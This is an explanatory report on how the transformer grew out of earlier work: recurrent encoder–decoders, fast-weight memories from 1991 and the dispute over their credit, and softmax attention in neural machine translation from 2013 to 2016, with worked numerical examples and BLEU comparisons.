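# How the transformer grew out of earlier attention and memory mechanisms

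## What a transformer is and what it means to ask how original it was

The transformer is a design for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training on examples. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in June 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a system for translating English into German and French, and it has since become the standard design for large language models. It has changed little since then. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared the language model GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and found them structurally similar. The newer models mark word order differently, use a more efficient variant of attention and have a different activation function. Some recent models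 depart further by mixing in other mechanisms, but the largest and most capable open-weight models that Raschka surveyed in *Beyond Standard LLMs* are still transformers.

People disagree about whether this design was a conceptual leap or a recombination of known parts. The answer is also relevant to the newer question of whether an AI system doing research largely on its own could have found it. Answering either question requires some background on the networks that the transformer replaced.

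### Reading a sequence one step at a time

A neural network works on numbers, so text has to become numbers first. A program splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. The 2017 model for English and German used one vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for both languages, and each token's vector had 512 numbers in the smaller version of the model. Training adjusts these numbers along with all the others in the network.

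Before 2017 the usual network for text was recurrent. A recurrent network goes through the sequence in order and carries a state vector forward, which it updates at each token. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, wrote the update as

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here x_t is the vector of the token at position t, h_(t-1) is the state after the previous token, and f is a function whose learned weights are the same at every position. In the simplest version, the network multiplies x_t by one learned matrix and h_(t-1) by another, adds the results, and squeezes every entry into the range between 0 and 1. Everything the network retains of the text has to fit into h. In an example from *Queries, Keys, and Values*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a state of 768 numbers must summarise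 all 1,024 tokens of a passage before the network can tell which details will matter.

Simple recurrent networks learn poorly across long gaps because the error signal shrinks as training sends it back through the steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network with special units that carry this signal at constant strength and learned gates that control access to those units. The LSTM could learn across gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

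Translation poses a further problem because the output may differ from the input in length and word order. Cho and colleagues joined two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole source sentence, and its final state serves as a summary. The decoder starts from that summary and produces the translation one token at a time, using the previous token as input. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used the same arrangement with four-layer LSTMs and represented a sentence of any length with 8,000 numbers. Attention was soon introduced to relieve this bottleneck.

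At every step the decoder needs a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and it gets them from a function called the softmax. Given scores s_1 to s_m, the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_m))

The results are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, and a candidate whose score is far enough above the others gets nearly all the weight.

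Recurrent networks were slow to train because they must process a sequence one position at a time. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which researchers train most networks, performs thousands of multiplications at once, but a recurrent network cannot compute the state at position 50 until it has computed the state at position 49. The multiplications within one step can still run in parallel, and so can separate sentences, although Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many long sequences can be processed together. Sutskever and colleagues processed about 1,700 words per second on one GPU. They then spread the model over eight, with one GPU for each of the four layers and four for the softmax over 80,000 words, and reached 6,300 words per second. This was 3.7 times as fast, and training still took about ten days. The speedup probably fell short of eightfold partly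 because of communication between the GPUs, and not only because of recurrence.

Reading step by step also makes it harder to connect words that are far apart. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a blog post by one of the eight inventors, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network reading from left to right has to carry "bank" through four updates before it can use "river" to tell which kind of bank is meant. The path length is the number of operations a signal passes through between two positions, and the longer it is, the harder the connection is to learn.

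### Attention as a weighted average

Attention gives the network direct access to every stored position. A query vector represents the information sought at the current position. Each stored position has a key vector, which the network compares with the query to get a score, and a value vector, which holds the content to pass on. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

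Dive into Deep Learning works through an example small enough to check by hand. The query is (1, 1), and the score is the negative squared distance between query and key, so closer keys score higher.

| Key | Value | Score | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.67 | (0.67, 2.00) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | −2 | 0.09 | (0.36, 0.09) |
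| Output | | | 1.00 | (1.0, 2.1) |

The key (1, 1) matches the query exactly but gets only two-thirds of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises its share to 99.995 per cent. The scoring rule matters just as much. If the network instead scores by the dot product, multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results, the scores become 2, 3 and 0. The key (2, 1) then takes about 71 per cent of the weight, and the output moves to roughly (0.4, 0.8), even though the stored vectors are unchanged. Much of the history of attention consists of changes to the scoring rule and to where the queries, keys and values come from.

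The output changes smoothly with each of the vectors, so training can adjust them all in small steps. This would not work with an exact lookup, which either finds a record or fails. The formula is much older than its use in neural networks. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently used it to estimate a curve from data points, with the known inputs as keys, the known outputs as values and a fixed measure of distance as the score. Attention layers learn the comparison instead. Trainable matrices first turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, so that a verb can match its subject even though the two words have little else in common.

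In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Every token is compared with every other, so the layer can relate "bank" to "river" in a single operation, and all positions can be processed at the same time. The drawback is the memory and arithmetic this requires. A recurrent layer with a state of 768 numbers stores only those numbers however long the text is, while one attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 stores about 1.6 million for a text of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the length of a text also quadruples the number of comparisons.

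### The finished design, and how researchers score it

The 2017 transformer keeps the encoder and the decoder but removes the recurrence from both. Each is a stack of six layers. In an encoder layer, the token vectors go through self-attention, where they pick up information from the rest of the sentence, and then through a small network that treats each position separately. A decoder layer has another attention step between these two, with queries from the translation so far and keys and values from the encoder. The model uses scaled dot-product attention, which runs in several parallel copies called heads. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output, which keeps a deep stack trainable, and a normalisation step then rescales the result. Attention computes a weighted average, which is the same whatever the order of the items. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention* calls this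 weakness order blindness. To correct for it, the model adds a positional encoding to each token's vector before the first layer. A mask in the decoder blocks attention to later positions, so during training, when the correct translation is already available, the model can process all its positions at once. When it translates new text, it still produces one token at a time.

Researchers judged such systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a machine's output shares with a human translation. BLEU scores are comparable only on the same test set and language pair, and even then with care. When Sutskever and colleagues rescored the best English–French system of 2014 with their own script, its score rose from the published 35.8 to 37.0. On the English–German test in the 2017 paper, the best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble of several networks whose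 predictions are pooled. The smaller, "base" transformer scored 27.3 and the larger one 28.4. Because a change of script can move a score by more than one point, a one-point lead between papers is weak evidence of a better system, and a two-point lead is somewhat stronger.

The other measure is the amount of computation used in training, counted in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate the total. One counts the operations that the design requires and multiplies by the amount of training text. The other multiplies training time by the number of chips and their speed. Vaswani and colleagues used the second method for the larger model, multiplying 3.5 days by eight GPUs running at 9.5 trillion operations per second each to get 2.3 × 10^19. Epoch AI counted operations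 for the same model and got about 7 × 10^18, less than a third as much, so small differences in FLOPs mean little. But the English–German ensemble that the base transformer beat took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs to train, 23 times the base transformer's 3.3 × 10^18, and an error of this kind could not plausibly account for that difference.

### Four tests of originality

"Original" is too vague a word to argue over, so this report distinguishes recombinations from conceptual leaps. A recombination is a new design whose parts, and the reasons for combining them, had already been published. A conceptual leap is a new design that needed an idea not found in published parts or small variations of existing models. An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, implements and tests research ideas with little human direction. Four tests help to tell whether a design is a recombination or a conceptual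 leap.

One test of the transformer's originality is whether its parts already existed. If any part was new, the design may have been a leap, and a program that only assembles known components would have missed it. If all the parts existed, the design may have been a recombination, but this is far from certain, because almost any invention can be broken into old parts if the parts are small enough. By that standard, attention already existed in 1964. It is more useful to define a part as a component that a researcher in early 2017 could have copied from a paper into code.

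Had the reasons for combining the parts already been published? Known parts can go uncombined for years because nobody sees why they belong together. Here the obvious reasons are that recurrence leaves chips idle and that long paths make learning hard. If earlier papers had stated both problems and proposed attention as the solution, a careful reader, or a machine with access to the same papers, could have reached the design by argument. If the literature instead gave grounds for keeping recurrence, someone had to disbelieve it, which would be the strongest case that combining old parts took a leap. Even then, a machine could have found the design by trial and error, which requires no reasons, only a set of candidates wide enough to include the right one, though in practice people have usually chosen the candidates.

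If groups outside the team were one or two changes away from the transformer, that would be strong evidence for recombination. It would also suggest that a program starting from published models had only a short distance to search. We would learn little from finding no such group, since perhaps few people tried. A group would also have to have worked independently, so a colleague who had already heard the idea does not count as a second discoverer.

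We can also ask whether a small experiment could have shown that the combination worked. The answer has almost no bearing on whether the design was a leap, because a leap can be easy to confirm, but it may matter more than anything else for an automated researcher. A system with poor judgement about which ideas are promising can make up for it with many trials, provided that each one takes little compute and success shows early. The base transformer trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. A thousand runs of that size would occupy one such machine for 500 days and take about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, three times what Vaswani and colleagues estimated for a single English–French ensemble of Google's previous translation system. A large company could have paid for that. But the search would succeed only if the right design were among the thousand and worked on its first trial. A design that seems to fail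 until someone adjusts the training procedure would be discarded, unless a person or program had some reason to persist with it.

The machine question is hard to test directly because current language models have learned from text that describes the transformer at length. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose choosing a historical breakthrough and giving an AI system only the knowledge available before it. *Introducing talkie* takes up a similar idea with a language model whose knowledge stops in 1930, and repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on material up to 1911 could have discovered general relativity. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, use ordinary models and restate landmark ideas as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. This is easier to arrange but a weaker safeguard, since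 a model may recognise the reworded idea.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues from Einstein's path to general relativity that generative AI lacks a mechanism for forming new explanatory hypotheses. Even if that is right, it counts against a machine discovering the transformer only if the design required such a hypothesis, which a recombination of existing mechanisms would not.

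## Fast weights and the claim of a transformer in 1991

The oldest candidate for a published version of the transformer's central mechanism is a technical report that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-invented the LSTM, wrote at the Technical University of Munich in March 1991. It describes neural networks that change the weights of other networks. In *Munich 1991*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) call this system "the first kind of Transformer". The claim has a sound mathematical basis, but only for a simplified form of attention that the 2017 transformer does not use.

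### One network that programs another

Training normally sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed while the network processes a text. Only its activations, such as the state vector of a recurrent network, change from token to token, so its memory of the text is small. A recurrent network with a state of 1,000 numbers has a million weights connecting that state to itself, but those weights can't store anything about the text.

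Fast weights are weights that change during reading. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed a version in 1981, and Hinton and Plaut proposed another in 1987. But neither proposal included a way to learn how the fast weights should change, as Irie and Gershman recount in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025). Hinton and Plaut trained fast and slow weights by the same method, except that the learning rates differed.

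*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991), a conference paper, uses a second network for this. At each step, a slow network receives the current input and changes the weights of a fast network. The fast network also receives an input and produces the answer, so the same input can lead to different answers depending on the slow network's earlier changes. Training adjusts only the slow network, by propagating errors in the answer back through the fast weights to the slow network's outputs.

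The simplest arrangement gives the slow network one output for every fast weight, which becomes impractical for large networks, since a fast network with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Schmidhuber's alternative gives the slow network one output for each unit where a fast connection starts, a group called FROM, and one for each unit where a connection ends, a group called TO. Each fast weight changes by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects, so the same fast network requires only 1,024 outputs. Multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another in this way produces a matrix called their outer product.

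Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, tested the system on two small tasks. In one, the network watched a stream of events labelled A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after an A. It learned this within 300 time steps with one output per weight and within 800 with outer products. In the other, it had to remember which of three slots a car was parked in while random inputs distracted it, and it needed up to 6,000 steps. The paper gives an outer-product result only for the first task. The fast network there had only three weights, and the outer product required four outputs to set them, one more than the simpler arrangement.

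The main attraction of fast weights was storage. According to the abstract of Schmidhuber's *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), a journal article on the same method, a single weight may be enough to hold information over time where a recurrent network would use a whole unit. The conference paper also mentions, as a by-product, that two feedforward networks can solve tasks that "only dynamic recurrent networks were supposed to solve". So the aim of replacing ordinary recurrent networks was in print 26 years before the transformer, but Schmidhuber wanted more memory per unit, while the 2017 team wanted to process all positions at once.

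### From outer products to attention

In current terms, the FROM outputs form a key k_t, the TO outputs form a value v_t, and the input to the fast network is the query q_t. Suppose that the fast weights W start at zero and that each token simply adds its outer product to them:

W_t = W_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

The superscript T lays the key on its side as a row, which makes v_t k_t^T a matrix. After t tokens, W_t is the sum of all the outer products so far. The fast network multiplies this sum by the query, and multiplying each term separately gives the same result:

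W_t q_t = v_1 (k_1 · q_t) + v_2 (k_2 · q_t) + … + v_t (k_t · q_t)

The output is a sum of the values, each weighted by the dot product of its key and the query, which is attention without the softmax.

Two tokens are enough to check this. Let the first have key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), and let the second have key (0, 1) and value (0, 2). The first outer product is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the second outer product changes the rows to (3, 0) and (1, 2). For the query (2, 1), the matrix gives 3×2 + 0×1 = 6 and 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the output is (6, 4). Attention gives the same output without building a matrix. The query's dot products with the two keys are 2 and 1, and 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (0, 2) = (6, 4).

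A softmax would turn the scores 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and give an output of about (2.2, 1.3). Doubling the query to (4, 2) doubles the fast-weight output to (12, 8), but the first token still counts twice as much as the second. With a softmax, the first token's share rises from 73 to 88 per cent. A network can therefore learn to concentrate on one token by making its queries longer, but only if it has a softmax.

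Long texts take much less memory and computation without the softmax. Each attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads, with keys and values of 64 numbers each. Storing these for 1,024 tokens takes about 1.6 million numbers per layer. Fast weights of the same dimensions would take 12 matrices of 64 by 64, or about 49,000 numbers, however long the text became. The computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, which is why researchers call this mechanism linear attention.

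The networks Bergner trained did not match these equations exactly. After each update, the program passed every fast weight through a function that squeezed it between 0 and 1. This prevents W_t from separating into one term per token, so the derivation of attention from outer products no longer holds. The conference paper's general formula does permit plain addition, and Irie and Gershman attribute the purely additive version to the 1992 article. The method thus included linear attention as a special case, but the reported 1991 runs tested a closely related method.

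### The equivalence proofs and the limits of a fixed memory

Researchers explained the connection to attention before the transformer existed. In October 2016, Ba, Hinton and colleagues added fast weights to a recurrent network in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. The network's state vector served as key, value and query, and old entries faded by 5 per cent per step. The researchers derived the same sum of dot products and described the fast weights as "exactly equivalent to attending to past hidden vectors", apart from the fading. They used this equivalence in their experiments, storing the past states and comparing them with the current one, because a separate weight matrix for every sequence would have made it impractical to train on many sequences at once.

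In one test, the network read letter-digit pairs followed by one of the letters, as in "c9k8j3f1??c", and had to give the matching digit. With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights got 1.8 per cent wrong and an LSTM 61 per cent. With 100 units, neither made any errors. Fast weights helped when the state was small, but the test suited them well, as Ba and colleagues acknowledged. Their network also kept the step-by-step recurrence that the transformer removed eight months later.

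In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved that the linear form of transformer self-attention is equivalent to a fast-weight system. Katharopoulos and colleagues had made self-attention linear in 2020 by replacing the exponential of k · q in the softmax with φ(k) · φ(q), where the function φ is applied to keys and queries separately. The model can then add up the outer products of v and φ(k) as it reads, and keep a running total to normalise the weights. Apart from the normalisation, this is the additive fast-weight update. The proof does not extend to ordinary softmax attention, because no φ with finitely many outputs reproduces the exponential exactly.

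Schlag and colleagues also used the fast-weight view to work out how much such a memory can hold. A key retrieves its own value cleanly only if it is at right angles to all the other keys, and at most 64 vectors of 64 numbers can all be at right angles to each other. In their retrieval test with keys of that size, errors appeared once about 60 pairs were stored. The memory in the two-token example above is already full. Adding a third token with key (1, 1) and value (5, 0) changes the rows of the matrix to (8, 5) and (1, 2). The query (1, 0) then returns (8, 1) instead of the first token's value, (3, 1).

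Their remedy was to correct the memory instead of only adding to it. Suppose that a fast-weight memory records where a car is parked, with the key (1, 0) standing for the car and a value of (1, 0, 0) for the first slot. The car later moves to the third slot, (0, 0, 1). Plain addition leaves (1, 0, 1), which places the car in both slots. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train networks, first reads out the old value and then writes only the difference:

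W_t = W_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − W_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

Here β_t is a learned number that sets how strongly to correct. When β_t is 1, the network reads (1, 0, 0) from memory, adds (−1, 0, 1) and gets (0, 0, 1). The rule helps the network reuse its memory space but does not add independent directions. Irie and Gershman report that it has consistently performed better than plain addition, including in language modelling. They treat many newer recurrent and linear alternatives to the transformer as fast-weight systems with different update rules.

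### What the 1991 system lacked

The experiments of 1991 and the transformer of 2017 differ in nearly everything around the shared algebra.

| | Munich experiments, 1991 | Transformer, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One weight matrix of fixed size | A key and a value for every token |
| Query | The input itself | A learned transformation of the token's vector |
| Weights on the values | Dot products, if updates are purely additive | Softmax of scaled dot products |
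| Depth | No hidden units in either network | Six encoder and six decoder layers |
| Heads | One | Several in parallel |
| Largest test | Toy tasks with three fast weights | Translation between natural languages |

Some of these gaps have little to do with the quality of the idea. Schmidhuber estimates that computing cost a million times as much in 1991 as in 2022, and nobody could have trained a large translation model on the machines of the time. Limited computing also partly explains the missing layers and heads, which are of little use in a network with three fast weights.

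The lack of a softmax is harder to dismiss, because it still reduces performance on modern hardware. Irie and Gershman report that linear transformers perform well below ordinary ones in practice, and they attribute the difference to the softmax's ability to pick out one item from a large memory. Without the softmax, an attention layer that stores every key and value computes the same output as a fast-weight matrix of fixed size. Normalisation seems to matter less than Schmidhuber's current name for the 1991 system, the "unnormalized linear Transformer", suggests, since later linear models have worked well without dividing by the total. The exponential in the softmax allows sharp selection, and the 1991 system had no counterpart to it.

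Parallel processing would have been easier to achieve. The slow network computed its outputs from the current input alone, so with purely additive updates a program could have calculated every key and value of a sequence at once and then compared them all with every query. The 1991 paper instead describes updates one step at a time, and the squeezing function made that order necessary. A small change to the equations would have made the system parallel, but the paper was concerned with storage and gave no reason to make that change.

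### Who should get the credit

Schmidhuber has pressed the claim for years. Analytics India Magazine quotes a complaint that Ashish Vaswani, the first-named author of the 2017 paper, failed to mention this earlier work. *Deep Learning* (2020), a history on Schmidhuber's website at the Swiss institute IDSIA, calls the 1991 system "the first Transformer variant" in its February 2026 version. It presents the system's linear growth in computation as an advantage and adds that no journal in 1991 would have accepted a network whose computation grew quadratically. David Ha of Sakana AI went further in the preface to the June 2026 essay, writing that "virtually every core building block" of modern language models appeared in Munich within a few months of 1991.

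Turing Post, a technology newsletter, objected that the 1992 article does not use the word "attention". The 1991 conference paper does not use it either. In his own history, Schmidhuber dates the terminology to a 1993 paper on a recurrent extension of the system, which described learning "internal spotlights of attention". The objection is correct but settles little, because a mechanism can exist before it has its current name, and the equations are better evidence of what the system did.

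In *Five Months in Munich*, an essay prepared with some help from AI, the newsletter writer akmaier accepts the equivalence but still credits the 2017 team with combining scaled attention, multiple heads, positional information and a training recipe suited to the hardware. akmaier also repeats Schmidhuber's rule that inventors deserve credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which method Schmidhuber invented. Based on the equations, it was linear attention with learned keys and values. Calling this a transformer stretches the term, because the design has neither the softmax nor the deep stack.

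Mathematical equivalence is also a poor guide to priority when the mathematics is simple. Irie and Gershman point out that Aizerman and colleagues used the same derivation in 1964 to show that a simple trained classifier can be rewritten as a comparison between a new input and stored examples. In 1972, Kohonen described a memory that stored pairs as outer products. Kernel regression, the weighted average that Nadaraya and Watson used in 1964, even divided by the total of its weights, as the softmax does and the 1991 system did not. If equivalence alone established priority, much of the credit would go to work from the 1960s and 1970s. Schmidhuber's distinctive contribution was a network that learned by gradient descent what to write into an outer-product memory.

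The formal resemblance cannot show that anyone built the transformer from fast weights, because the linear transformer of 2020 simplified the 2017 design and the detailed comparison with the Munich work came afterwards. Whether fast weights influenced the transformer matters for credit, but much less for whether the parts already existed. A researcher in early 2017 could have copied the outer-product update from the 1992 article, or read in Ba and colleagues that it amounted to a kind of attention. That researcher would still have needed the softmax, which was available in the attention used for machine translation. According to Dzmitry Bahdanau, that line of work began in Montreal independently of Schmidhuber's.

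## Attention in neural machine translation, 2013–2016

Softmax attention entered machine translation as a fix for the encoder–decoder, whose encoder had to fit every sentence, however long, into one fixed-size vector. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained an encoder–decoder on English–French pairs of up to 30 words and compared it with Moses, a phrase-based system that assembles translations from a large table of short phrases. The network's quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, while Moses tended to score higher on long sentences than on short ones. Over the whole test set, the network scored 13.9 BLEU and Moses 33.3. Part of the gap came from the network's vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, the network scored 27.0 and Moses 35.4.

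The network could badly mistranslate long sentences. One source sentence described the difficulty of reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools. The network's French version was about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood-collection company.

Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation for their network's poor translations of long sentences was that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long, complicated sentence. Their experiment did not isolate this cause, because they trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words. Sutskever and colleagues' LSTM at Google also used a fixed-length vector, yet it translated long sentences well. Its vector was eight times as large, and the LSTM processed the source sentence in reverse order.

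Reversing the source sentences raised the BLEU score of Sutskever and colleagues' translation model from 25.9 to 30.6. Suppose the words a, b and c translate as α, β and γ. In the normal order, the network processes a b c α β γ, and each word is three steps from its translation. With the source reversed, the order is c b a α β γ, and the distances are one, three and five steps. The average is still three, but a is next to α, so training can pick up that connection easily and build on it. Sutskever and colleagues offered this as a partial explanation. They had expected the reversal to help the beginning of a translation and harm the end, but long sentences improved too.

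Reversal presumably helps most when the two languages have similar word order, and it keeps the fixed vector. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), from the same Montreal laboratory as Cho's paper, also keeps the fixed vector, and cuts a long sentence into segments to translate separately. This improved long translations considerably, but it could damage fluency, punctuation and capitalisation because the model translated each segment without the context of the others.

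### A soft window for handwriting

A mechanism that avoided the single vector already existed for handwriting synthesis. Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a recurrent network that turns typed text into handwriting by predicting a series of pen positions. An average letter takes more than 25 positions, but the number varies with size and style, so the network has to keep track of which letter it is writing. Graves first tried an RNN transducer, an earlier model that processes two sequences with separate recurrent networks and then combines their outputs, but the early results were discouraging.

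Graves then gave the network a "soft window" onto the text. At each step t, the network outputs a centre κ_t, a sharpness β_t and a strength α_t, and the letter at position u gets the weight

φ(t, u) = α_t exp(−β_t (κ_t − u)²)

The window's output is the sum of the letter vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the word "the", with α and β both equal to 1, the weights on t, h and e are 0.37, 1 and 0.37 when the centre is at position 2. When the centre moves to 2.5, halfway between h and e, the weights become 0.11, 0.78 and 0.78. The full model adds up ten such curves to get each weight.

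This is close to attention, with κ_t as the query and the position numbers as the keys, so the network cannot search for a letter by its identity. At each step the network adds a positive amount to the previous centre, so the centre moves only forwards. Graves found adding to the previous centre essential for aligning the text with the pen. Moving only forwards works for handwriting, which follows its text in order, but a German translation of an English sentence may need the last source word early on.

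### Bahdanau's model step by step

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed both restrictions by making the attention weights depend on the content of each position and letting the decoder take information from anywhere in the source sentence.

The encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the source from left to right and the other from right to left. Each has a state of 1,000 numbers. For source word j, the model joins the two states at that word into a vector h_j of 2,000 numbers. This vector covers the whole sentence but mostly describes the word and its neighbours, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best. The encoder keeps all of these vectors, so its memory grows with the length of the sentence.

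Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, it compares its current state s_(i-1) with every h_j:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i-1) + U h_j)

W and U are learned matrices, v is a learned vector, and tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. The score is called additive because it adds the transformed state to the transformed source vector. For example, if W s is (1, −1) and U h is (1, 1) for the first source word and (−1, 1) for the second, the sums are (2, 0) and (0, 0). Applying tanh gives (0.96, 0) and (0, 0). If v is (2, 2), taking the dot product with v gives scores of 1.93 and 0.

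The softmax gives weights of 87 and 13 per cent, and the weighted average of the source vectors is the context vector:

c_i = α_i1 h_1 + α_i2 h_2 + … + α_in h_n

The decoder computes its next state from c_i, its previous state and the word it has just written, and then predicts the next word. In current terms, s_(i-1) is the query and each h_j serves as both key and value. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that the model would reduce to their group's earlier encoder–decoder if c_i were always the final state of the left-to-right encoder, so attention generalised that earlier model.

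The training data doesn't mark which source words correspond to which French words. Training compares the predicted translation with the correct one and sends the error back through the weighted average and the softmax, adjusting the scoring network together with the encoder and decoder. The learned weights still look much like a translator's word alignments. For "European Economic Area", the model put most weight on "Area" as it wrote "zone", then worked backwards through the other two words. To translate "the" in "the man", it used both words, because it needed "man" to choose "l'" over "le" or "la".

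### How much attention helped

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their model and a plain encoder–decoder on the same English–French data, first with sentences of up to 30 words and then with sentences of up to 50. The right-hand column covers only sentences without unknown words.

| Model | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
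| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, longer training | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Differences of seven to nine points are far too large to come from the scoring script. The attention model trained on short sentences beat the plain model trained on longer ones, and the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline in translation quality at that length or beyond. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the plain model turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into "based on his state of health", while the attention model translated the whole sentence correctly.

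Attention may not account for all of the improvement, because the model with attention also had a second encoder network, which read backwards. On the other hand, the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words went through only 288,000 training updates in about 110 hours, compared with 600,000 for its plain counterpart in about the same time on the same type of GPU.

The attention model compared less favourably with other systems. It beat Moses only on sentences without unknown words and after longer training, although Moses also used an extra 418 million words of monolingual text. A single LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues, with four layers, a much larger vocabulary and no attention, scored 30.6 on the full test set, two points above the best attention model. In 2014, a team with enough hardware could still get a better overall score without attention. The evidence for attention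 came from the controlled comparison and the results on long sentences.

### How Bahdanau found it

Dzmitry Bahdanau later described the discovery in an email to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes and summarises. Bahdanau had joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal as an intern, doubtful that a vector could represent a sequence of words, and was working on translation with Kyunghyun Cho. To avoid the bottleneck, he first considered using two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation. The idea came from the RNN transducer, which Graves had tried for handwriting. Bahdanau judged the two-cursor approach impractical for translation and too complicated to finish during the internship.

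The second version moved both cursors together, so that the decoder would use roughly the fifth source word when writing the fifth word of the translation. This fixed alignment worked, but Bahdanau found it inelegant. The third version let the decoder "learn to search where to put the cursor in the source sequence". Bahdanau remembered doing translation exercises in English at school, his gaze moving back and forth between the two texts. A softmax and a weighted average made this search trainable, and the method "worked great from the very first try".

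Cho gave a similar account in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026). Bahdanau came in one morning and sketched the idea on paper, and about halfway through Cho sensed that it would work. Three or four days later, they had an implementation that confirmed it. Both researchers also mention competition from Google. The Montreal group trained on one GPU and knew that Sutskever's team was using eight. Cho recalls concluding that a university could not win with more data or computing power and would need better algorithms.

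These recollections of a success date from about a decade later and probably leave out some dead ends. They agree, though, that the decisive experiment was short and required few resources. The steps leading to it were also small, since a fixed diagonal is already an alignment and the last change was to let the network learn it. An automated researcher could in principle take such steps by trial and error if someone had given it the encoder–decoder and a reason to change how the decoder gets its information. Bahdanau has since called the idea inevitable once GPUs were fast enough, and says that it did not draw on neural Turing machines, a contemporary design with an external memory.

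Bahdanau called the model RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" to the paper in one of the final revisions. Bahdanau remembered it being added to the conclusion, but it appears three times in a passage describing the decoder. Bengio knew of earlier networks that attended to parts of an image, including work by Larochelle and Hinton from 2010. When Turing Post interviewed him, he compared the old encoder–decoder to someone who reads a whole book in French and then writes the English translation from memory. With attention, the translator can look back at the French text for every word.

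### Dot products and matrix hardware

The additive score runs a small neural network on every pair of source and target words. Luong, Pham and Manning, at Stanford, tried simpler alternatives in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). In the formulas below, h is the decoder's state and k is the encoder's state at one source word. The BLEU scores are for English–German with attention over the whole source sentence.

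| Score | Formula | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Computed from h alone | 18.1 |
| Dot | h · k | 18.6 |
| General | h · (W k) | 17.3 |
| Concat | v · tanh(W [h; k]) | Not reported |

The dot score has no learned weights, so training must make matching encoder and decoder states point in similar directions. The general score inserts a learned matrix W between the two states. The concat score joins the states into one vector before multiplying by a learned matrix, which is another way of writing Bahdanau's additive score.

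The dot score did best in this comparison, but it beat a method that ignores the content of the source words by only half a point. Its advantage grew to 1.2 points when the researchers used the attention weights to find and replace unknown words, which suggests that it had learned better alignments. The test is weak evidence about the additive score, because Luong and colleagues suspected that their poor results with concat came from their own simplification, which had fixed part of the matrix W instead of learning it. They also restricted attention to a window of 21 source positions around a predicted centre, which reached 19.0 with the general score.

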